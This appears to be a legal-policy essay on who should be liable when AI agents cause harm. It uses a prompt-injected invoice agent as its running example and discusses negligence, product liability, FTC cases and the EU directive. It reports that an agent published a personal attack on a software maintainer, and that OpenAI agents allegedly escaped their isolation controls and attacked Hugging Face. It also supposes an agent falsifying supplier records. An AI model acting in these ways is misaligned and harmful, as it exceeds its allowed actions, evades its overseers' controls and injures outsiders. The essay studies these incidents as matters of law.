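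Supporters have two replies. The first is that some agents can cause physical harm, including through other people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform on which agents hire humans for physical tasks, and warns that the workers may not know they are taking part in a crime. The second, and better, reply is that a gap in the common law is a reason to legislate. A statute could state that deployers owe the duty to people who lose money, as Oregon's gun-storage law already covers damaged property. The lower stakes count against copying the criminal penalties. Years in prison may suit a person who leaves a gun where a child can reach it, but would be hard to justify for a firm that gave an agent an overly broad access token.

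The remaining difference is that a thief has to physically reach a gun, while an attacker can email the invoice agent from any country. In *Jupin* the duty depended on a known, dangerous person having access to the house, and in *Jones* the claim failed because there was no such person. A deployer will rarely know who the attacker is, so on that reasoning it resembles the owner of the hunting camp, who won in *Jones*.

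But the firm gave strangers a way in when it connected the agent to a mailbox that anyone can write to. It doesn't have to predict which stranger will try, just as a Massachusetts gun owner must engage the lock without knowing who might steal the gun. Sending an email also isn't the kind of break-in that Oregon's burglary exception covers.

However, courts have mostly refused to hold gun owners liable for crimes committed with stolen guns, and *A Second Amendment Right to Be Negligent?* defends those refusals as ordinary tort doctrine. The gun comparison therefore supports a new statute more than it supports the claim that deployers already owe this duty.

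### Car keys, animals and company cards

Keys left in a car are a closer match for a stolen credential. A car key, like an API key, works for whoever holds it, and its owner can easily prevent the theft. American courts have long disagreed about whether a driver who leaves the keys behind is liable when the thief runs someone over, so the comparison does not settle the law. It also covers only theft, whereas a hijacker leaves the credential in place and gets the agent to misuse it.

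Krook proposes treating the user as the "keeper" of an agent, on the model of the UK's Animals Act 1971. A keeper who knew that the agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be strictly liable for the harm. The model suits cases where an agent acts without instructions, as animals do. Krook concedes that an agent may never have misbehaved before, so its user would not know it was dangerous and would escape liability. Under the Act, keepers of species classed as dangerous, such as tigers, are liable whatever they knew about the individual animal. Legislators would have to decide whether to apply that rule to agents or to make liability depend on what the user knew, as the Act does for dogs.

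Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* puts frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Courts seem even less likely to impose it on a small firm that uses an agent to pay bills. The animal comparison also misses that a deployer can temporarily remove an agent's means of causing harm, such as its bank access, which a keeper cannot do with a tiger's claws.

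The invoice agent's daily work most resembles that of an employee with a company card. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, drew a comparison with employment, where employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) who regrets giving the agent wide discretion is still bound by its reasonable acts. An employer can also be directly at fault. Gabison and Xian describe negligent selection (choosing an agent without reasonable checks) and negligent supervision (failing to monitor it properly). *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

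Employment law cannot simply replace gun-storage law as the model, because an employer's automatic liability requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent is not a legal person that can commit one. Nor can the firm rely on fear of dismissal or prosecution to restrain the agent. But the employer's own duties of selection and supervision do not require the agent to commit a wrong, and they apply while the work is going on. They are a better guide than storage law to what a deployer should do about hijacking and uninstructed action, though storage law is the better guide to credential theft and to how a legislature could impose precautions before anyone is hurt.

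### Agents that people run for themselves

Gun-storage laws bind private individuals, so the comparison gives no reason to exempt people who run agents at home. Their agents can harm outsiders just as much. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of a software project reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to contribute to projects and to blog, and had not reviewed the post.

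*How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises an objection by asking whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear the risk of a prompt injection they could not have foreseen. A gun owner can understand a lock, but many people who connect an assistant to their email accept the settings they are shown and cannot test them. A victim who wins a judgment against such a person may also collect little. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which would pay victims quickly without proof of who was to blame.

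The duty can cover individuals if the standard of reasonable care varies with the deployer. Someone who uses a mainstream assistant for personal errands could comply by leaving its protections on and connecting only the accounts it needs. A hobbyist who runs their own agent, switches off its approval prompts and lets it publish under its own name has made the kind of choices a firm makes, and should meet a similar standard. Yao would likewise hold an informed decision to put an agent into autonomous mode against the user who made it, but would not let the developer treat that decision as permission for everything the agent then does. A sole trader whose assistant can reach clients' money or medical records should also meet the firm's standard, because the clients face the same risk however small the business is.

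## The case that existing negligence law and voluntary standards are enough

Opponents of a new safe-storage duty can argue that an AI agent is just another powerful account on a firm's systems, so the ordinary duty to take reasonable care already covers it. They can also argue that attacks on agents change too fast for a binding rule, so the main safeguards should be voluntary standards, contracts and insurance.

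### An agent as a privileged account

In *AI agents raise new cybersecurity and liability questions*, Hengesbaugh endorses a Forbes article that recommends treating AI agents like privileged users, security teams' term for people with unusual power over a system, such as administrators who can change other people's permissions. According to the article, a firm should know which agents it is running, who owns them, what each can reach, what it can do without human approval, whether anyone monitors it, and whether the firm can cut off its access at once.

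Firms can already ask these questions about their administrators. On this view, a court hearing a claim over the invoice agent could decide it without a special law for AI agents, by asking whether the firm took reasonable care of an account that can pay bills and write to customers.

Hengesbaugh, who chairs the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, expects a firm whose agent is exploited to face the usual consequences, including regulators, class actions and lost customers. He calls harm to other companies "the wild card". If an attacker used a firm's agent to plant malware in files that the firm regularly exchanges with business partners, for example, the firm's liability would depend on its contracts and on questions such as whether it could have foreseen the harm. Someone can see agents as ordinary privileged accounts and still want a statute, however. Hengesbaugh thinks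 AI regulation could help firms here, because a firm that met a legal standard could argue that it had done its duty to the people harmed.

### Standards, contracts and insurance

If a statute required today's best defence against prompt injection, firms might have to keep paying for it after attackers had learned to bypass it. A standards body can usually revise its advice faster than a legislature can amend a law.

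The US government has also urged restraint, though for a different reason. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, to review investigations begun under the previous administration so that they do not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". This is an argument for less enforcement, but it doesn't show that voluntary measures would protect outsiders.

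Contracts can require precautions without new legislation. A large customer could refuse to deal with the small firm unless a person checks every change of bank details, and could update that demand when the contract is renewed. But contracts can also cap what a careless firm has to pay, and they rarely protect people who didn't sign them.

An insurer that would have to pay if a firm's AI agent were hijacked has good reason to ask how the firm controls the agent, and to charge careless firms more. It also sees claims from many firms, so it may learn which precautions work before any court does. But insurance depends on the courts' view of reasonable care and cannot replace it, because liability policies generally pay only what the policyholder legally owes. If negligence law gives a defrauded customer no claim, the insurer has little reason to demand precautions that would protect that customer.

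### How courts weigh a precaution

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an American appeal judge, Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide who should pay for a sunken barge. The barge, the *Anna C*, was moored in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour in January 1944. Its attendant went ashore at 5 p.m. one day. About 21 hours later, after a tug's crew had adjusted the barge's ropes, it broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak.

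Hand wrote that no general rule could determine when a barge needed an attendant. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Here is how the test might work for the invoice agent. All the figures are invented.

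- **Burden:** the firm could install a filter that holds any outgoing email containing bank details until an employee approves it. This would cost $800 a year, mostly in the employee's time.
- **Probability:** without the filter, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a hijacked agent will send customers a thief's account number.
- **Loss:** the customers would lose $100,000 between them.

The expected loss, P × L, is $2,000 a year. The filter would not catch every such email, so it is fairer to compare its $800 cost with the losses it would prevent. If it stopped three incidents in four, it would save an average of $1,500 a year, and the firm would be careless not to install it. The remaining expected loss would be $500 a year, so the firm would not have to spend another $800 even to eliminate it.

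If the yearly probability is 0.5 per cent, the filter would save only $375 a year, and the firm could reasonably do without it. The answer changes at just over 1 per cent, and a small firm is unlikely to know whether its probability is above or below that. Courts rarely have such figures either. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He relied on the short January days and how busy the harbour was in wartime, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless the attendant had an excuse. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

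The formula counts other people's losses as well as the firm's own. If a hijacking would cost the firm itself only $20,000, the filter would save it $300 a year, and a firm that considered only its own losses would not buy it. The prospect of paying for its customers' losses gives the firm a reason to buy the filter. The test also limits how much care the law can demand. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since an attendant has to go ashore sometimes. Similarly, requiring an employee to read every email before the agent does would leave the firm with little use for the agent.

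### When most of an industry skips a precaution

The small firm might reply that hardly anyone in its position uses such a filter. Hand had rejected a similar defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges, were travelling from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale struck the next day and two barges sank. A forecast broadcast the evening before the gale had warned of strengthening winds, but the tugs' radio sets, which belonged to their masters personally, were not working. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater after a milder forecast that morning.

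Only one company along the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually what most people in a trade do, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts have the final say, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of distant weather, so the tugs' owner was liable for not supplying them. The case was strictly about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but later courts have often cited it in negligence cases.

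*The T.J. Hooper* supports the argument that existing law is enough, because it lets a court require a precaution before an industry or a legislature does. It gives less support to relying mainly on voluntary standards, since a firm that follows one has good evidence of care but could still be found negligent. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court said that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

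### How negligence law reached data breaches

Courts have already had to apply the standard of reasonable care to a fast-changing security problem, the theft of personal data. In 2014, employees of UPMC, a medical centre in Pittsburgh, sued over a breach that exposed the personal and financial details of all 62,000 current and former staff. They alleged that UPMC had required them to supply this information and had stored it without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. They also alleged that thieves had used it to file false tax returns.

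The trial judge dismissed the claim for reasons that opponents of a safe-storage duty for AI agents could repeat today. He predicted hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. He found no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data and doubted that experts and juries could develop one. He also reasoned that companies already had an incentive to prevent breaches, and that better security would not necessarily prevent them. An appeal court agreed.

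In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed both lower-court decisions. It saw no need to create a new duty, because people whose own actions create a risk must already take reasonable care to protect others from it. UPMC had allegedly created such a risk by collecting the data and storing it insecurely. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty, because the alleged weaknesses were of a kind a criminal might exploit. The court also allowed negligence claims for purely financial loss where the duty exists independently of any contract.

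Customers who lost money to the hijacked invoice agent could argue that the firm created the risk by letting an agent that reads strangers' emails write to customers in the firm's name. *Dittman* may help them more than the gun cases do. UPMC's employees succeeded without alleging any specific threat, whereas the claim over Lawrence Secord's revolver failed because he had no warning of a particular danger.

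But the employees had to hand over their data to get or keep their jobs, and a small firm's customers have a looser connection with it. The Pennsylvania court also ruled before any trial, when it had to assume that the employees' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. Its views on financial loss do not bind other states. Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that most jurisdictions bar negligence claims for economic loss alone. In jurisdictions that do, the gap that Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole" remains.

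### The FTC's two court battles

The FTC can act even if no victim sues. Federal law lets it treat a business practice as unfair if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The Third Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, called this a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the probability and size of the harm with the cost of stronger security, much as Hand's formula does.

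The case concerned Wyndham, a hotel company that hackers had breached three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued in its reply brief that a command to "act reasonably" did not give it fair notice of what the law required. The judges disagreed, holding that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, even if the rule leaves some close calls.

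Wyndham's alleged conduct was also far from borderline. The FTC said the company had no firewall at critical points in its network and had let some users keep factory-set passwords. The court thought the risk of liability should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack, but it did not decide whether Wyndham's security had been inadequate.

The FTC was less successful when it tried to control a company's future conduct. After a file-sharing program on a billing manager's computer exposed a file of patients' information, the FTC ordered LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit set aside the order as too vague to enforce, although it traced the FTC's standard to the common law of negligence and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had broken it.

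The appeals judges imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of breaking the order by omitting some measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme did not need x, an equally qualified FTC expert would testify that it did, and the order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them. If the judge required x and it failed, the FTC could ask for y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the company. Breaking the order could cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day, so the company needed to know what the order required.

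Experts also disagree in ordinary negligence trials, but there a jury can choose between them when deciding whether past conduct was careless. A regulator ordering a firm to secure its invoice agent would need to name the measure, such as blocking payments to any account that an employee has not confirmed. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC* noted at the time that the ruling might lead the FTC to write more detailed orders, and so reveal more of what it considers reasonable.

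### Ohio's reward for following a standard

Ohio encourages firms to adopt a security standard without requiring them to. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354*, a business with a qualifying cybersecurity programme has a defence to tort claims (civil claims such as negligence) that its lack of reasonable security caused a breach of personal or restricted information. Laws of this kind are called safe harbours. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised industry framework, and *Section 1354.03* refers to the framework's current version. The legal standard can therefore change when experts revise the framework, which partly answers the complaint that law moves too slowly.

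The law firm Vorys, in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, described the law as the first of its kind in the United States but warned that the defence might be hard to prove. Many of the listed frameworks, including that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, have no standard certification process, so a company may have to persuade a court that it followed a framework. The dispute between experts could then resume, this time over whether the company complied.

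The defence would also cover only some of the harm that agents do. If a hijacker used the invoice agent to copy customers' personal records, the firm could probably invoke the defence. If the hijacker only had the agent send out a false account number, there might be no data breach, and ordinary negligence law would apply. A legislature could extend the defence to misuse of an agent's access. Firms would then have a reason to take the listed precautions, but a firm that ignored them would break no law, unlike a Massachusetts gun owner who ignored the state's storage rules.

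### Agent cases in 2025 and 2026

The FTC still enforces ordinary data security. It told Congress in February 2026 that it had brought more than 90 data security actions, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). In June 2026 it ordered an education company to strengthen its security after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026). Its order against Illusory Systems is closer to the invoice agent case because it concerned stolen money. Mondaq's *FTC Updates December 15-19 2025* reports that the company had to return money that hackers had stolen, set up a security programme and submit to regular outside assessments.

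None of these cases was about an agent. Nair's *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* counts at least 13 FTC actions involving AI between September 2024 and August 2026, and describes them all as deceptive-marketing cases. The count is weak evidence because the site that published it appears to use AI writers, but the agency's recent priorities make it plausible. FTC leaders said in 2025 that they had moved away from novel theories of unfairness, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*.

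The FTC has also withdrawn an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the FTC criticised its own earlier case for relying largely on the possibility that customers would misuse the tool. A case against a firm that had merely left its agent exposed might meet the same objection, though a case against a deployer whose agent had defrauded people would be stronger because it would involve identifiable victims.

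California went further on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

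OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was strengthening its safeguards. It said in response to California's lawsuit that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

OpenAI developed these agents, but it also ran them and controlled what they could access, so for this purpose it was their deployer too. California is relying on existing law, which fits the argument that no new duty is needed, but it did not sue for negligence. It alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders to end the alleged practices. The nuisance claim may fare better than the one in *Jupin*, because agents that attack a company without instructions are more like stored explosives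 than unloaded guns. As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether the state's theories are sound.

### Guidance that arrives after the harm

Supporters of a new duty object that lawsuits come too late and give other firms too little guidance. Hackers first breached Wyndham in 2008, and the appeal ruling came in 2015. UPMC's employees waited more than four years to learn that their employer owed them a duty at all. If a ruling on a firm's AI agent took as long, the firm might already be using a different model with different tools and facing different attacks.

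Most FTC data-security cases never produce a ruling. Ambro (2015), writing for the Third Circuit in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp*, said that the vast majority had ended in settlement. The court agreed with Wyndham that the resulting consent orders, in which companies admit no liability, were "of little use" for working out what the law specifically required. Private suits may not clarify the law either. Open Legal Blog Archive's *What the FTC Win on Data Breaches Means* (2015) describes a brief, joined by the consumer group Public Citizen, arguing that private suits over data breaches "are difficult to bring".

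People harmed by an agent may also struggle to find out what happened. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A customer who has lost a few thousand dollars has far less power to investigate than a state attorney general.

Defenders of existing law can reply that liability affects firms before anyone is hurt, because they take precautions to avoid paying later. They can also argue that firms can learn more from settled cases than the objection allows. The Third Circuit found that the FTC's allegations against Wyndham closely matched those in the agency's 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions. A 2007 FTC guidebook had also advised against many of the practices for which Wyndham was later sued. The court thought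 that the company could have taken warning from both, even though neither was binding. A storage statute does not guarantee early enforcement either, since the authorities may not discover an unlocked gun until someone has misused it.

This reply is more convincing for large companies than for small ones. When the Third Circuit's judges asked how businesses in 2008 would have known to consult FTC complaints, the agency answered that "a careful general counsel" pays attention to them. A five-person firm has no general counsel, and the complaints in *Wyndham* were mostly about firewalls, passwords, encryption and monitoring anyway. They would have helped the firm protect its bank credential from theft, but not decide what an agent should be allowed to do after reading a stranger's email.

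## The case for putting the duty on AI developers and tool makers

Even if a five-person firm knew exactly how its invoice agent should treat a stranger's email, it could not make the model behave that way. The weakness that lets an attacker hijack the agent is part of the model, and usually only the developer can retrain the model, because it keeps the weights private. The firm can reword its instructions, put checks around the model or switch to a competitor's model with the same weakness.

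The firm also inherits most of its settings. If a mail connector requests permission to read, send and delete in a single step, nearly everyone who installs it will click "allow", so the connector's maker in effect chooses its customers' permissions. The maker can also correct that choice cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 small firms use the connector and each pays a consultant $400 to narrow its permissions, for a total of $20 million. If the maker could ship the narrower setting for $200,000, the same protection would cost a hundredth as much and would also reach firms that had never heard of prompt injection.

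*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) uses the standard term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm most easily. The maker of a model or connector will often fit that description. It can also learn from attacks on thousands of customers, while each customer sees only the attacks on itself. Anat Lior, the law professor who compared AI agents with employees, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may also bear some when their choices contribute to the harm.

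The case for putting the duty on developers and tool makers is stronger for permission settings than for weaknesses in the model itself. Connector makers already know how to offer narrower permissions, but no developer has produced a model that reliably separates instructions from data. Legal scholars disagree about whether developers should be liable for a flaw they could not have fixed, and about whether negligence, strict liability or product liability should apply.

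### Negligence and the malfunction rule

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. He prefers it to the alternatives partly because it covers everything a developer does, including training, testing and monitoring after release. It also lets courts consider a model's benefits to people who never pay for it. A developer that had to pay for every injury might remove useful abilities from its models along with harmful ones.

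A customer who lost money to the invoice agent would still struggle to prove that the developer was careless. The evidence is in the developer's test records, which only an expert can interpret. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them and rely on them for access to models.

He therefore proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, a jury should be able to find the developer careless on that evidence alone. Courts already draw this kind of inference in other accidents. Barrels do not usually fall out of warehouse windows unless somebody was careless, so a pedestrian hit by one does not have to show who dropped it. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. Under a stronger version of the rule, it would have to persuade the jury of this to avoid losing the case.

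Ramakrishnan suggests several tests for a malfunction, such as whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or whether it broke a clear expectation of safety. If the invoice agent edited a supplier's record to push a disputed bill through, that would probably count as a malfunction, because a clerk who did the same would be falsifying records. Hijacking is harder to classify, because a clerk who believes a forged email and sends customers the thief's account number has been deceived but has not committed fraud. The customer would have to argue that people expect a firm's software not to take orders from strangers, and the developer might reply that it had warned deployers about this risk.

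The malfunction rule also helps only to prove breach. Because the customer's loss is purely financial, a court would first have to accept Ramakrishnan's wider duty, which covers AI conduct that would be wrongdoing if a person did it. An agent tricked by a thief may fall outside that duty for the same reason as the clerk. His proposals would therefore help victims of uninstructed actions more than victims of hijacking.

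### Strict liability for a flaw nobody can fix

Weil, a law professor, identified two gaps in American law in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish. Weil would make developers strictly liable and let courts award punitive damages more freely. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. A court then cannot name any reasonable precaution that the developer missed, so a negligence claim fails.

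If developers are liable only for carelessness, and every developer has tried and failed to fix prompt injection, none of them is liable and the customer bears the loss. Under strict liability the developer would pay anyway, so it would have a reason to fund research into a fix and, in the meantime, to steer customers away from the riskiest uses.

Ramakrishnan answers that a developer can be careless simply by releasing a dangerous model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This argument is less convincing for the model in the invoice agent, which is useful to most customers and dangerous mainly when somebody connects it to both a public mailbox and a bank. A court is unlikely to hold that nobody should have sold it, so Weil's argument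 is stronger on hijacking.

However, existing strict liability doctrine would not help this customer much. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and Ramakrishnan thinks sending email efficiently cannot plausibly count as one. Courts have also generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users. He cites a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Torts that the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale.

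Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts to extend the ultrahazardous-activity doctrine to advanced AI but concedes that it has traditionally concerned physical harm, not lost money or stolen data. The firm using the model could still be liable under Porcaro's version, which might make a model's host and its user jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole loss from either of them.

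A legislature could remove these limits, but Ramakrishnan argues against a general rule of strict liability, which would make a developer pay when a criminal used its efficient email tool to spread malware. Weil replies that governments should subsidise AI's wider benefits directly. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a developer with a general subsidy would still have reason to block any useful feature that attracted lawsuits.

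He also worries about companies that could not pay for the damage they cause. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule does give it a reason, because the extra care might persuade a jury to clear it. The same reasoning applies to a hobbyist with $5,000 in savings who publishes a bank connector.

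Some opponents think it is too early for either negligence or strict liability. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that the norms for AI are too new for society to rely on tort law and that differing state rules would disadvantage small developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replies to him. His point about new norms is a better objection to negligence than to strict liability, because only negligence depends on a standard of care.

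### Defective models and defective connectors

Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product even if they never bought anything from it. Sharkey traces this to the early 20th-century case *MacPherson v. Buick*. Before it, only the dealer could sue Buick over a defective car, but afterwards the driver or a pedestrian injured by the car could sue too. The firm's customer is in much the same position as the pedestrian.

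The customer's chances would depend on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, such as a hairline crack in one bottle, and the maker is liable for it even if it was careful. A design defect means the blueprint itself is unsafe. For these, most American courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some require the victim to point to a reasonable alternative design.

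Every copy of a model shares the same weakness to prompt injection, which suggests a design defect, but the customer suing the developer could not point to a rival model without it. A claim against the connector's maker would be easier because there is an obvious alternative design, a connector with separate permissions for reading and sending.

Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which could make a developer strictly liable for it. He recommends targeted changes like this one instead of a new legal regime because he thinks AI agents mostly resemble traditional products. Ramakrishnan doubts that a flaw running through a whole product line can be a manufacturing defect. He seems to be right about prompt injection, because nobody knows of training data that would remove the weakness.

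The developer might also argue that it supplied only a component. American courts have disagreed about how far this excuses a manufacturer. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held, under maritime law, that the maker of equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that another company added. California's highest court had ruled the other way in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against every hazard of other companies' parts. Even under *DeVries*, the duty arises only if the maker has no reason to think that users will realise the danger. As warnings about prompt injection spread, *DeVries* becomes a weaker basis for imposing a duty on developers.

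Product liability has other gaps. In the United States it typically covers injuries and damaged property, not money that a customer sends to a thief. It also covers only products sold or distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan notes that it would therefore exclude agents that a developer runs internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. A volunteer's free connector would probably not be covered either. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida held in 2025 that an AI chatbot was one.

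### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) settles that question for member states by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's machine or in the cloud. The definition includes AI systems but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. Agents on sale before then generally stay under the 1985 rules.

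A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, required courts to consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effect of other products likely to be used with the product. The final law kept both factors. Poor security can therefore make an agent defective, and a court can consider how the agent behaves once someone connects it to a mailbox.

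The manufacturer also remains responsible for security updates while it controls the software, and it cannot reduce its liability to a victim by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw. Courts can order it to disclose evidence. If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, courts must presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it, which resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, but a firm that merely uses an agent is generally not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies the agent.

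All this favours putting responsibility on developers and tool makers, but few of the invoice agent's victims could claim under the directive. Only people can claim, not companies, which excludes the firm, its suppliers and its business customers. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Financial loss alone does not count, so a private customer who paid the thief would probably have no claim either. A family would have a much better case if a hijacked agent on their home computer wiped their photographs.

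### Why liability can discourage testing

If a developer measures how often its model obeys malicious emails, it can use the results to show that it took care, but victims' lawyers can also use them to show that it knew of the danger, and perhaps to seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability of any kind therefore discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. It may even encourage riskier releases, because a developer that offers a model through its own servers has logs that could connect the model to an attack, whereas if it lets people download the model, victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used.

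Sharkey expects lawsuits to have nearly the opposite effect, because suits over medicines have uncovered dangers that regulators missed. Those suits have also given manufacturers a reason to keep monitoring their drugs. However, drug companies must run clinical trials before they can sell a drug, so they cannot avoid creating evidence. American AI developers have no comparable obligation.

Ramakrishnan doubts that it would be enough to penalise developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent investigators. He concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do. Sharkey likewise favours combining safety review before release with lawsuits afterwards. Both would add a duty that applies before anyone is hurt, as a gun-storage law does.

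### What only the firm knows

Only the firm can say which permissions its task requires. Neither the developer nor the connector's maker knows that this firm has 40 regular suppliers, never pays more than $10,000 without the owner's approval and has no reason to email customers about bank details. Both sell to organisations with different needs, and another business might want its agent to send account numbers to customers every day.

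Ramakrishnan makes a similar point with the example of a university that obtains a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. A developer could make the same argument about a firm that gave an invoice agent access it did not need.

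Ramakrishnan uses *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) to argue for a duty on developers, but the case also supports a duty on deployers. New York's highest court let a negligent-supervision claim go ahead against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The loss was purely financial, but the bank allegedly knew, or should have known, that the employee might commit fraud. As the employer, the bank is most like the firm that put the agent to work.

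### Dividing one loss between three parties

Suppose the hijacked invoice agent emails the thief's account number to the firm's customers, who lose $100,000. If the mail connector offered only full access, the firm could not let the agent read invoices without also letting it send messages. The connector's maker would then deserve most of the blame, although the firm might have found a better connector. If the connector had a read-only setting but the firm allowed the agent to send messages in case that was useful later, the firm would deserve most of the blame.

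The developer's share would grow if the firm had a good reason to allow sending, such as telling suppliers when to expect payment, and had followed all the setup advice. The developer might then update the model, see in its own tests that the new version was twice as likely to obey instructions in emails, and release it without telling anyone. In that case, the firm could hardly have known about the change, and the developer could have delayed the update.

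Many American courts let a jury divide fault by percentage. If the jury assigned 50 per cent to the connector's maker, 30 per cent to the firm and 20 per cent to the developer, their shares of the $100,000 loss would be $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the customers could collect the full amount from any one of the three, which could then try to recover the others' shares. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the customers would lose $50,000 if the connector's maker were a volunteer with no money, so the choice of rule could matter more to them than the exact percentages.

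The three parties could face different kinds of liability. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different harms call for negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation. For example, a legislature could extend product liability to financial losses caused by a connector's unsafe default settings and leave the firm's choice of permissions to negligence law.

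### What vendors' contracts do

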